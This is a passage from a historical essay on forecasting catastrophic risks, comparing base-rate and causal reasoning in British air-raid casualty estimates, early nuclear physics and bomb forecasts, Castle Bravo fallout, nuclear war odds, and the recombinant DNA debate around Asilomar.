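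The expected tonnage rose as Germany rearmed. The 1924 estimate was 100 tons on London on the first day. The estimate for Britain was 150 tons a day in 1934 and 644 in 1937. Planners reached the 1937 figure by a causal calculation, estimating how many bombers Germany would have and what they could carry, then subtracting for aircraft sent to France, bad weather and losses. Each time the tonnage rose, officials multiplied it by 50 again to estimate casualties. In 1937 a government committee assumed a 60-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, a post on a blog about the history of British fears of bombing, combines the planners' final assumptions of 3,500 tons on the first day, 700 a day afterwards and 24 deaths per ton, which come to about 1.1 million deaths over 60 days.

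Titmuss, in *Arithmetic of Stress*, compares the forecasts with what happened.

| | Pre-war assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | About 8,200 tons in 1940 and 1941 together |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Share of casualties who died | One third | About one fifth |
| Deaths in Britain | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |

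The count of deaths is fairly certain. *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, an appendix to the same history, gives 60,595 or 62,464, depending on whom the authorities included. The tonnage is much less certain because, for most of the bombing, officials had to infer it from the number of German flights. *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, another appendix, puts the total at about 71,000 tons, but German claims imply a total more than twice as high.

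Even the lower figure is about double the 36,000 tons implied by the committee's 1.8 million casualties at 50 per ton. Those bombs fell over more than five years and killed a tenth as many people as the committee had forecast. The planners badly overestimated the rate of bombing, but they overestimated the harm per ton even more.

### Why the count failed

The multiplier of 52 casualties per ton rested on very little data. Titmuss found in *The Expected Consequences* that it came from 1,088 casualties and an estimated 21 tons of bombs, which a later official count revised to about 24.5 tons. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, a crush at the entrance to a shelter caused 28, and a single hit on a printing works killed or injured 123 people. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure had come from.

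But the small, flawed sample explains only part of the failure. Excluding casualties from the shells and the crush, and using the later tonnage, the rate is still about 38 casualties per ton, roughly twice what British cities suffered in 1940 and 1941. The rate also stays high without the two raids that caused over 40% of the casualties. On the Air Staff's own figures, the other fourteen caused nearly 48 casualties per ton.

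The rest of the gap probably reflects changed conditions. The number of people a bomb hurts depends on how many live nearby and how many of them are under cover. In London in early 1941, casualties ranged from 2.9 per ton where fewer than five people lived on each acre to about 20 where more than forty did. By then many people had left the crowded centre, and others slept in shelters. The government had organised much of this because of the forecast, so the multiplier described what would happen to a city that took no such precautions. It was useful for deciding whether to build shelters, but a poor guide to how many people would die once they existed. A fixed rate would also have become wrong within days under the attack the planners feared, because deaths and people fleeing would have thinned out the population.

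The government received a better base rate before the war. In 1938 officials raised their multiplier to 72 casualties per ton after raids on Barcelona that March, when 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. About six months later the Home Office received figures for nearly all of the Spanish Civil War, which showed 17.2 casualties per ton across 730 tons dropped on the city. That rate was within the range British cities later suffered. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether everyone who needed this figure saw it, or what they made of it.

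The planners had reasons not to rely on the largest sample. In 1938 nobody could be sure that London would fare like Barcelona over a whole war rather than like Barcelona in its worst month, when the attack looked more like the one the planners feared. They also thought it their duty to prepare for the worst. Their more avoidable mistake was to treat a cautious planning figure as a prediction. Giving a range from 17 to 72 would have shown how uncertain they were.

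The fear of panic had even less evidence behind it. In 1938 a committee of London psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three to four million cases in six months. Titmuss found hardly anything in the files to support such views beyond instinct. Officials saw the crowds that had sheltered in Underground stations in 1917 and 1918 as a sign of panic, although people had few other places to go. A professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry of Health in May 1939 that acute mental illness had not risen markedly there, and it did not rise markedly in Britain during the raids of 1940 either.

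The planners underestimated how much homelessness the raids would cause. Each ton of high explosive dropped on a large city made about 80 people temporarily homeless and another 35 permanently homeless. By June 1941, the raids had left about 2.25 million people homeless, most of them temporarily. Officials had forecast damage to buildings but had given little thought to where the occupants would go.

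Scientists working from causes also left homeless people out of their forecast. In June 1940 J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, then attached to the Ministry of Home Security, used new data on the destructive power of bombs to forecast the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on a typical English town, and happened to choose Coventry. After the attack on Coventry that November, a government publication called their forecast of damage and casualties exactly right. But Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers came, and that they dropped half as many bombs as the forecast assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb did about twice the harm that Bernal and Garwood had calculated. That error is smaller than the threefold one in the Air Staff's multiplier, and in the opposite direction.

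## The nuclear chain reaction and the bomb

The Air Staff could count the casualties from earlier bombs, but physicists who wondered in the early 1930s whether anyone could use the energy inside atoms had only a record of disappointments. Most of them reasoned from causes instead. Over the next thirty years, scientists made confident forecasts about atomic power, the bomb, the safety of testing it and the chance of nuclear war.

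### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed a quarter-century of research for the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Physicists could already turn one element into another by firing particles at its nuclei, and some of these reactions released energy. Rutherford warned anyone who hoped to use them as a source of power that "such expectations are the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*.

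Rutherford's reasoning was causal. Nuclei are tiny and repel the positively charged particles physicists were firing at them, so nearly every particle missed. According to the Times report quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), Rutherford accepted that a single collision might release more energy than the particle brought, but not that the process would produce a net gain on average. If each hit returned 30 times the energy of one particle, but only one particle in a million hit, experimenters would get back 0.003% of the energy they put in.

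*Splitting the Atom* (1933), a press cable printed in the Ashburton Guardian, gave a different argument, that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. This argument relied on the record, which did look poor. *Energy in the Atom* (1921), in the New Zealand Herald, reported that the physicist O. W. Richardson had told the same association that year that controlled atomic energy would be an "illimitable supply of power", but by 1933 nobody had come close to controlling it.

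But the record did not justify Rutherford's confidence. Physicists first transmuted an element artificially in 1919. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives about a 38% chance that someone would start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction within the next nine years, which is how long it took. That is probably too high. Assuming a 1% chance in the first year, instead of Laplace's 50%, gives about 7%. Backreaction also describes the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford's public denials were deliberate. If so, they may not show what he privately expected.

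### The element Szilard could not find

That autumn, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was thinking about Rutherford's remark when he saw a way around the problem. Neutrons, discovered the year before, carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would supply the particles for two more, and experimenters would have to supply only the first neutron. That neutron would lead to about 1,000 after ten steps and about a million after twenty.

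Rutherford's argument omitted the chain reaction and covered only reactions that people had to keep supplying from outside. He already knew of the neutron, the main thing a chain reaction needed, and described it in the same address as a powerful tool for research. But Szilard had no element that behaved as his idea required.

On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines Szilard's secret patent, which Szilard first filed in June 1934 and completed in April 1935. One of the proposed chains relied on pairs of neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. Another used a reaction in beryllium that absorbs energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks that someone reading the patent at the time could reasonably have dismissed it. A reader who had studied Szilard's work replied that bound neutrons were a respectable idea, because Rutherford had suggested them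 in 1920.

Szilard eventually gave up too. His reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, describe experiments in 1938 on indium, whose odd behaviour had raised his hopes. The experiments revealed an ordinary explanation, and on 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, a process now called fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal.

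He had drawn a reasonable conclusion from a run of failures, but the record was wrong because Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. Anyone compiling a base rate in 1938 would have counted that experiment as another failure.

### Fermi's ten per cent

The fragments of a split uranium nucleus contain more neutrons than stable atoms of their kind, so Szilard expected them to emit some. He asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Fermi, who was now in New York, to keep the idea secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked him why, he said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it.

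People now cite this exchange in arguments about AI, as in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is better evidence for Rabi's point about stakes than for trusting whoever is most worried. People retell the story because Szilard turned out to be right, but one occurrence of an event forecast at 10% does not show that the forecast was too low. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which for Fermi meant playing down the possibility and for Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

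They could settle the first part of the disagreement cheaply. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium to make a neutron source, and joined Walter Zinn, who already had suitable equipment at Columbia University. On 3 March 1939 the two saw the extra neutrons after one afternoon's work. Fermi also found them in a separate experiment, as did a French group led by Frédéric Joliot. Early estimates ranged from about two to three and a half neutrons per fission.

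A chain reaction also needs enough of those neutrons to split another nucleus:

new fissions per fission = neutrons released × share that cause another fission

A chain reaction keeps going only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. If each fission releases two neutrons, at least half of them must split another nucleus. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium mixed with water, which slows neutrons down. They found that the uranium released more neutrons than it absorbed, and were inclined to think the mixture would sustain a reaction. The physicist George Placzek told them it would not, because the water itself absorbed too many neutrons and using less of it would make the uranium absorb more. Szilard turned to graphite, and in December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago used it to run the first reactor.

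### Too little uranium, but the right answer

Whether anyone could make a bomb was a separate question. Niels Bohr worked out in 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. It is very hard to separate from the rest, which is chemically almost identical. Edward Teller, another physicist on the American project, later recalled Bohr saying that nobody could do it without turning the whole country into a factory.

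In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that earlier arguments "seemed to exclude" a bomb but had overlooked a possibility. Most earlier calculations had assumed ordinary uranium, but Frisch had asked how much pure uranium-235 would sustain an explosive reaction.

Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about 600 grams. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, 77 times as much. The error came mainly from overestimating how readily a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, which they had to guess. If neutrons split nuclei easily, they travel only a short way before doing so, so even in a small lump enough of them split a nucleus before they escape. Mass grows with the cube of width, so a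 lump about four times too narrow is about 77 times too light.

Physicists still disagree about how excusable the guess was. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that it was not unreasonable at the time. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) objects that the assumed value was twenty times the one known in 1940, and that the memorandum also ignored neutron scattering, a known effect. Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls the estimate far too low but the analysis "fundamentally sound".

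The conclusion held because it did not depend on the exact amount. A rich government could obtain 600 grams of uranium-235 and could also, at vastly greater expense, obtain 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls were partly lucky, though. If the true amount had been many tonnes, an error of the same size would have led them to promise a bomb that nobody could make in time for the war. Bohr was nearly right about the effort required, but he misjudged how much a country at war would spend. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

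Frisch and Peierls also forecast the harm. They estimated an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, while the Hiroshima bomb was equal to about 15,000 tons. But they foresaw that such a bomb could destroy the centre of a city, that wind would spread radioactive material, and that civilian deaths might make the weapon unsuitable for Britain to use. They also thought that the only effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one.

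A base rate would have helped little in judging whether a bomb was feasible, and would probably have misled forecasters about timing. The closest precedent was chemical explosives, where twenty years passed between the first nitroglycerine in 1847 and Alfred Nobel's patent for dynamite in 1867. Fission went from a laboratory in Berlin to a test explosion in New Mexico in less than seven years. The earlier timeline would have been a poor guide to a wartime programme with almost unlimited money, much as peacetime vaccine timelines were in 2020.

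### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more energy, heat the surrounding air and perhaps spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific leader of the bomb project, travelled to Michigan to discuss this in private with Arthur Compton, another of its leaders. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and said later that he had not believed in the possibility "from the first minute".

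Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. A fire in the air can spread only if the burning region gains energy faster than it loses it. They therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Where they lacked measurements, they chose values that made a fire more likely in the calculation. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6 at one extreme temperature, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

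This is a strong kind of mechanistic argument because even assumptions that lean towards disaster don't lead to one. But the report's conclusion was less certain than people often suppose. As Wellerstein points out in another post on Restricted Data, the report ended by calling for more work because of "the complexity of the argument" and the lack of experimental evidence. It also left open a distant possibility that air could burn in some other way. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory in California found that no explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Even if the oceans contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

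The best-known figure for the risk that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere is probably not a real estimate. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton supposedly said that the project would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller. The physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the three-in-a-million version in 1975. Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", in a letter quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He also said that Buck had misunderstood Compton. According to Nautilus, parts of the interview may never have taken place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

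Bethe had the physics right. Comparing energy gains with losses gives a yes-or-no answer, which in this case was no. A forecaster in 1945 still had to allow for a mistake in the argument, as Ord and colleagues recommend. That October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the scientists were then extrapolating further from what they knew.

Before the first nuclear test, there was no base rate for a bomb igniting the atmosphere, and the one that has built up since is a worse guide than the physics. Countries have exploded roughly 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere without igniting it. From that record, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one will ignite it at about 1 in 500, but anyone who accepts the energy calculation should reject that figure as too high.

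### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times the 6 megatons its designers expected. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to an unrecognised contribution from the fusion fuel, the lithium-7 reaction mentioned earlier.

It is less clear that the designers forgot about this form of lithium. In a reply to a reader of *Castle Bravo revisited*, Wellerstein (2013) notes that the laboratory already planned to test it separately, so the designers must have made some estimate of how it would behave. As he understands it, they were unsure whether it would react well. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that the exact cause of the miscalculation remains classified.

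The designers' best guess was badly wrong, but the official history *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) found that they had also calculated an upper limit and sent it to the test's leaders on 18 February. The actual yield of 15 megatons fell within that limit. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had used an even higher limit when deciding how far away to keep aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

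The forecast of fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud, did much more harm. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls more than a hundred miles away, and the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. It also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen, one of whom died that September. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, blamed a shift in the wind, but Kunkle and Ristvet found that the wind forecast had been essentially correct. They also concluded that the atolls would have been contaminated even if the yield had been as expected.

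The planners had relied on a single earlier case, a 10.4-megaton test called Mike that had also exploded on a coral reef, in 1952. Mike's fallout had blown over open sea, where, as Wellerstein notes, nobody seems to have been measuring it. Investigators could account for only about 5% of Mike's debris, and the planners inferred that most of the debris from such a large explosion stayed high in the atmosphere. They did add safety margins for Bravo by plotting fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, including smaller particles and allowing the debris to spread more widely. But they still assumed that much of the debris would stay above the weather, so the margins did not correct the main error.

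Counting past cases would have been more cautious here. Even if the Mike test had been as harmless as it looked, Laplace's rule would give, after one safe case, a 1 in 3 chance of serious fallout from the next such test. That figure is crude, but one success could prove little. The planners treated it as confirming a causal theory that nobody had tested properly.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

Some mid-century thinkers considered nuclear war almost inevitable. Life magazine's 1957 obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb, reported that he thought war with the Soviet Union was only a matter of time and had favoured striking first. In December 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow made a causal argument in a speech to American scientists. If countries did not agree to limit nuclear weapons, he said, the arms race would speed up and more states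 would join it. China and several others would then have bombs within six years, and he called it a certainty that within ten, "some of those bombs are going off".

A base rate calculated in 1960 would have been alarming too. After 15 years without nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a 38% chance of one in the next ten. Other precedents were mixed. States had used most of the weapons they had built, but the European armies of the Second World War held large stocks of poison gas and did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

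No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The table shows how likely 81 years without nuclear war would be if the chance of one were the same every year. The first row uses the annual chance that would make war within ten years 90% likely, which is less than the certainty Snow claimed.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of one within 10 years | Chance of none in 81 years |
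|---|---|---|
| 21% | 90% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 5% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 18% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 92% |

The record is therefore very strong evidence against a constant risk as high as Snow's forecast implied. But it is weak evidence for 0.1% a year over 1%, since it is only about twice as likely under the lower rate. Over a century, a 1% annual risk means a 63% chance of nuclear war, compared with about 10% for a 0.1% annual risk. Laplace's rule now gives about a 1.2% chance of nuclear war in the next year and roughly even odds over the next 81 years.

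The risk also varied from year to year. Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy had put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If it was one in three, and every other year was perfectly safe, there was still a two in three chance of no nuclear war in 81 years. A long record without nuclear war can therefore include a few extremely dangerous weeks. Survivorship bias is a smaller problem here than for human extinction, except with the largest wars.

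We also cannot tell from the record why no war happened. Frisch and Peierls had expected the threat of retaliation to matter, and many people credit it with keeping the peace. But the same 81 years would be unsurprising whether the threat deterred leaders well, or deterred them poorly and they were lucky.

It is also not a clean test of Snow's argument, which depended on countries failing to reach an agreement. One step in his argument held, since China exploded its first bomb in 1964. But in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The National Security Archive traces the movement behind that treaty partly to the outcry over Castle Bravo. The treaty was much narrower than the limits Snow wanted, and the arms race continued for decades. His claim of certainty was too strong, but we can't tell how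 far off he was because we don't know what would have happened without the treaty.

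## Recombinant DNA: a feared harm that experiments tested

In the 1970s biologists feared that recombinant DNA research could cause a disaster. They could test most of the steps leading to it separately, whereas nobody can test in a laboratory whether a crisis will end in nuclear war. Within about five years the results had convinced many of the people who raised the alarm that they had overestimated the risk.

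Researchers make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut genetic material from different organisms and join the pieces. They put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it whenever it divides and may also make the protein that an added gene codes for. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The feared harm involved four steps: a modified bacterium would escape from the laboratory, survive in people, make something harmful such as a toxin or a cancer virus, and spread from person to person.

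### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, because *E. coli* grows in the gut. Pollack later called the state of the field a "pre-Hiroshima condition", because any of the viruses in use might turn out to cause cancer in people. Berg postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

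Polio vaccine had already exposed people to SV40, because manufacturers grew it in monkey kidney cells and some batches contained the virus. Specialists who met in January 1973 found no sign that cancer had become more common among the several million people who had received the vaccine. That exposure was far larger than any laboratory accident could cause. But some cancers take decades to appear, and the specialists agreed that a fuller search was needed.

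That summer, researchers learned of an enzyme that made it easy to join almost any two pieces of DNA. A year later, in a letter to *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The committee reasoned that *E. coli* exchanges genes with bacteria that cause disease, so new DNA might spread widely with unpredictable effects. It gave no probabilities for any step in this argument and wrote that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,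 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

### Asilomar

The committee had also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counted 155 participants, 21 of them journalists, in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Most of the rest were molecular biologists. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. Fredrickson writes that they sheepishly admitted having too little experience.

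This mattered because the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, had been grown in artificial cultures since the 1920s and might no longer survive in people. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, presented evidence at the meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. The panel's report also included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. The South African biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. No technology could pass that test, and the discussion turned to safeguards.

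Brenner's main contribution was to promote "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and carrier DNA that could not survive outside the laboratory. The published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), combined this with four levels of physical barriers. These ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on leaving. The precautions were to match the estimated risk, start strict and change as knowledge improved. Some experiments would have to wait, including any that grew more than ten litres of bacteria able to make a harmful product.

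Only four or five people voted against the organisers' draft, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, adopted the draft as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in 1976. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, the guidelines let researchers do low-risk experiments on an open bench but required more containment for riskier ones.

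### Counting infections

Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, thought that molecular biologists had neglected what was already known about infectious disease. *Darwin, Pasteur, and the Andromeda Strain*, the Harvard Crimson's shortened version of a lecture he gave in January 1977, cites about 6,000 recorded laboratory infections in the history of microbiology, most of them from breathing in droplets. In 25 years of work with the most contagious and deadly organisms known, the US Army's laboratory at Camp Detrick had recorded 423 infections among its workers, none of which spread to anyone outside the laboratory. At the government's Communicable Disease Center, one infection in 150 had passed to a relative.

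In total, that is one case of outside spread in 573 infections. Laplace's rule would put the chance for the next infection at 2/575, or about 0.35%. Davis also mentioned about two dozen small outbreaks that had started in laboratories elsewhere, each involving a few outsiders. Dividing these by all 6,000 infections gives a similar rate of 0.4%. He expected *E. coli* to do even less harm, because people catch gut infections by swallowing the microbes, and modern sanitation controls such diseases well.

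These figures describe what happened after workers caught natural diseases, so they don't show how often gene splicing would create a new one. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, notes that people at the time had no clear reference class and relied on a variety of arguments. Nature produces very few extremely dangerous organisms, but a new method of making organisms might produce dangerous ones at a different rate. Grace also suggests a comparison with species that people have moved between continents, some of which have done great damage. But scientists already knew that mutant organisms were usually feeble.

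### Had nature already done the experiment?

Davis also argued that gene splicing was not really new. Cells in the gut wall die constantly and release their DNA among bacteria that can sometimes absorb it. The human population produces roughly 10²⁰ to 10²² gut bacteria a day, so even a very inefficient process must have put mammal genes into bacteria many times. If the resulting strains had thrived, biologists would have found stretches of mammal DNA in *E. coli*, but they had not.

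This argument starts from a mechanism, the uptake of DNA, and then treats evolution as a very long record of trials. It is quite strong evidence that such bacteria seldom outcompete ordinary ones, but weaker evidence that they are harmless, because a strain that dies out within days could still make one person ill. It also covers only combinations that arise in nature often enough to count as trials. A researcher can add a toxin gene together with the signals a bacterium needs to use it, a combination that may hardly ever arise by chance.

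Davis accepted that a bacterium carrying a strong toxin gene would endanger laboratory workers. But he said that a serious infection would require four unlikely events together, and that an experiment with random fragments of mammal DNA would add a fifth. He gave no figures for most of them. Three of his four reasons also concerned survival in the gut: K-12 had adapted to laboratory life, foreign DNA would weaken it further, and the guidelines required a specially disabled strain. Multiplying these as if they were independent would understate the risk.

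A citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had similar doubts about the reassuring arguments. The city council set up the board, which included a nurse, a social worker and an engineer, after Harvard announced plans for a laboratory with more containment. The board heard 75 hours of testimony. In *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), one member, Sheldon Krimsky, complained that scientists defending the research "argued from analogy" and extrapolated too far from a small amount of data. Some members doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in ordinary laboratories. The board allowed the work to proceed, with stricter safeguards than the NIH required.

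### Testing the links

Researchers tested survival first, by having people swallow K-12. Smith and Anderson each published results in *Nature* in 1975. According to Davis's summary of the British tests, the bacteria disappeared from volunteers' stools within a few days, even after a much larger dose than an accident would deliver. The NIH rules set a stricter standard for the specially disabled strains, allowing no more than one cell in 100 million to survive. Davis thought survival was the wrong thing to measure, because a bacterium could pass its added DNA to a hardier one before dying. He wanted tests of how often that happened.

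In June 1977 specialists in gut infections reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired it, reported to the NIH that K-12 did not settle in the human gut, and that there was no evidence that non-transmissible carrier DNA spread from it to other gut bacteria. Researchers had also deliberately given K-12 known disease-causing genes and had failed to turn it into a fully dangerous strain. This was the strongest result, because it tested the feared outcome under conditions that favoured it. If deliberate attempts could not make K-12 fully dangerous, a random piece of DNA was unlikely to do so.

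Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH then tested whether bacteria could deliver a virus to an animal. They used polyoma, a mouse virus that can infect at tiny doses, so the mice were sensitive detectors. They put the virus's complete DNA into disabled K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. In papers published in *Science* in March 1979, they reported that bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. The viral DNA could infect mice once the researchers cut it free from its carrier, so the genes still worked, but the bacteria had not delivered them in a usable form.

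Injections did infect some mice when the team used a virus that infects bacteria as the carrier and inserted two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end. Even then, they were much less infectious than polyoma itself. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* later that year that the tests had not assessed all the risks. They had a point, since the experiments covered one virus and one weakened host, and did not test bacteria that make a toxin. But the results were good evidence that the risk that had stopped Berg, a tumour virus reaching people inside *E. coli*, was low.

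Berg had changed his mind by then. An article in Distillations magazine for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar in February 2025 describes a television interview from March 1977 in which he said that raising the alarm had been "the right thing to do" at the time, but that he did not know whether he would do it again. That October he wrote that the evidence did not support his early fear of novel organisms spreading widely, and he opposed a bill in Congress to regulate the research.

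### Brenner's score

Britain tried to turn the causal chain into a number. Its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group adopted a scheme of Brenner's in the late 1970s that scored each experiment on three factors:

risk score = access × expression × damage

Access was the chance that the organism or its DNA would get into a person and reach cells it could affect. Expression was the chance that the added gene would make its product there, and damage was the chance that the product would do harm. Suppose a disabled strain scored one in a million for access, and its added gene scored one in a thousand each for expression and damage. Multiplying the three gives 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. If a researcher switched to a strain that survived a thousand times better, the result would rise to one in a billion and the experiment would need stricter containment.

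The scheme made people state which link they were relying on, and a committee could revise one factor without starting again. But most of the values were rough judgments in steps of about a thousandfold, so their product was more useful for ranking experiments than for estimating the probability of an accident. The scheme also had no separate term for spread between people.

Safety guidance from the University of York now tells researchers not to rely on the scheme. It was meant to judge whether adding a foreign gene would make a host more hazardous, but in many cases it did not reliably indicate the right containment, especially as genetic changes became more complex and researchers opened up pathways that the formula omitted.

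### Why nothing happened

The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978, a few weeks before the polyoma papers appeared, and went on revising them every few months. Grace writes that by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on the research. Companies now grow modified *E. coli* by the thousands of litres to make insulin and other drugs. There is no known case of the epidemic people feared in 1974, caused by a gut bacterium that gene splicing had made dangerous.

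The absence of a disaster does not refute the scientists' forecast. They had said that harm was possible and that they lacked data, and the Asilomar summary said that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than suspected. If someone had given the disaster a 1% chance, its not happening would be very weak evidence that 1% was too high. A better criticism is that the scientists consulted too few specialists in infectious disease, who could have told them in 1974 that K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

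Another explanation is that the precautions worked. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, harm should have become more common after the rules loosened and the amount of research grew enormously. If ordinary bench work with K-12 caused an outbreak once in 1,000 projects, the chance of none in 10,000 projects would be about 1 in 22,000. The long safe record under loose rules therefore favours a third explanation, that the harm was never likely. The survival tests and the failed attempts to make K-12 dangerous also support this explanation, because their results did not depend on containment.

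The record does not show whether weakened hosts were a necessary precaution, because researchers kept using them after they gave up the air locks. Separating the effect of the hosts from the harmlessness of the added DNA would require a comparison with hosts that do live in people, and the record there is less reassuring. Laboratory workers have caught engineered strains of vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccine, which infects people without any engineering. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that their modified mousepox virus killed mice that normally resist the disease. An added gene can therefore make an organism unexpectedly dangerous when the organism already spreads well in its host.

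Slow harms are also harder to rule out. An outbreak of food poisoning would attract attention within days, but a small rise in cancer among laboratory staff might not. For this reason, the Cambridge board wanted a national registry of people doing the work. Records of how often modified bacteria escaped on hands or clothing would help too. If escapes were common and the people exposed stayed healthy for decades, containment could not explain their good health.

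When scientists and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the anniversary, they discussed mirror bacteria, among other subjects. Nobody has made these organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade immune defences and natural predators. Davis's argument from nature is no reassurance here, because as far as anyone knows such bacteria have never evolved. But researchers can still test some steps in the predicted path to harm without building the organism, for instance by checking how immune systems respond to individual mirror-image molecules.

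### One accident rate, two methods

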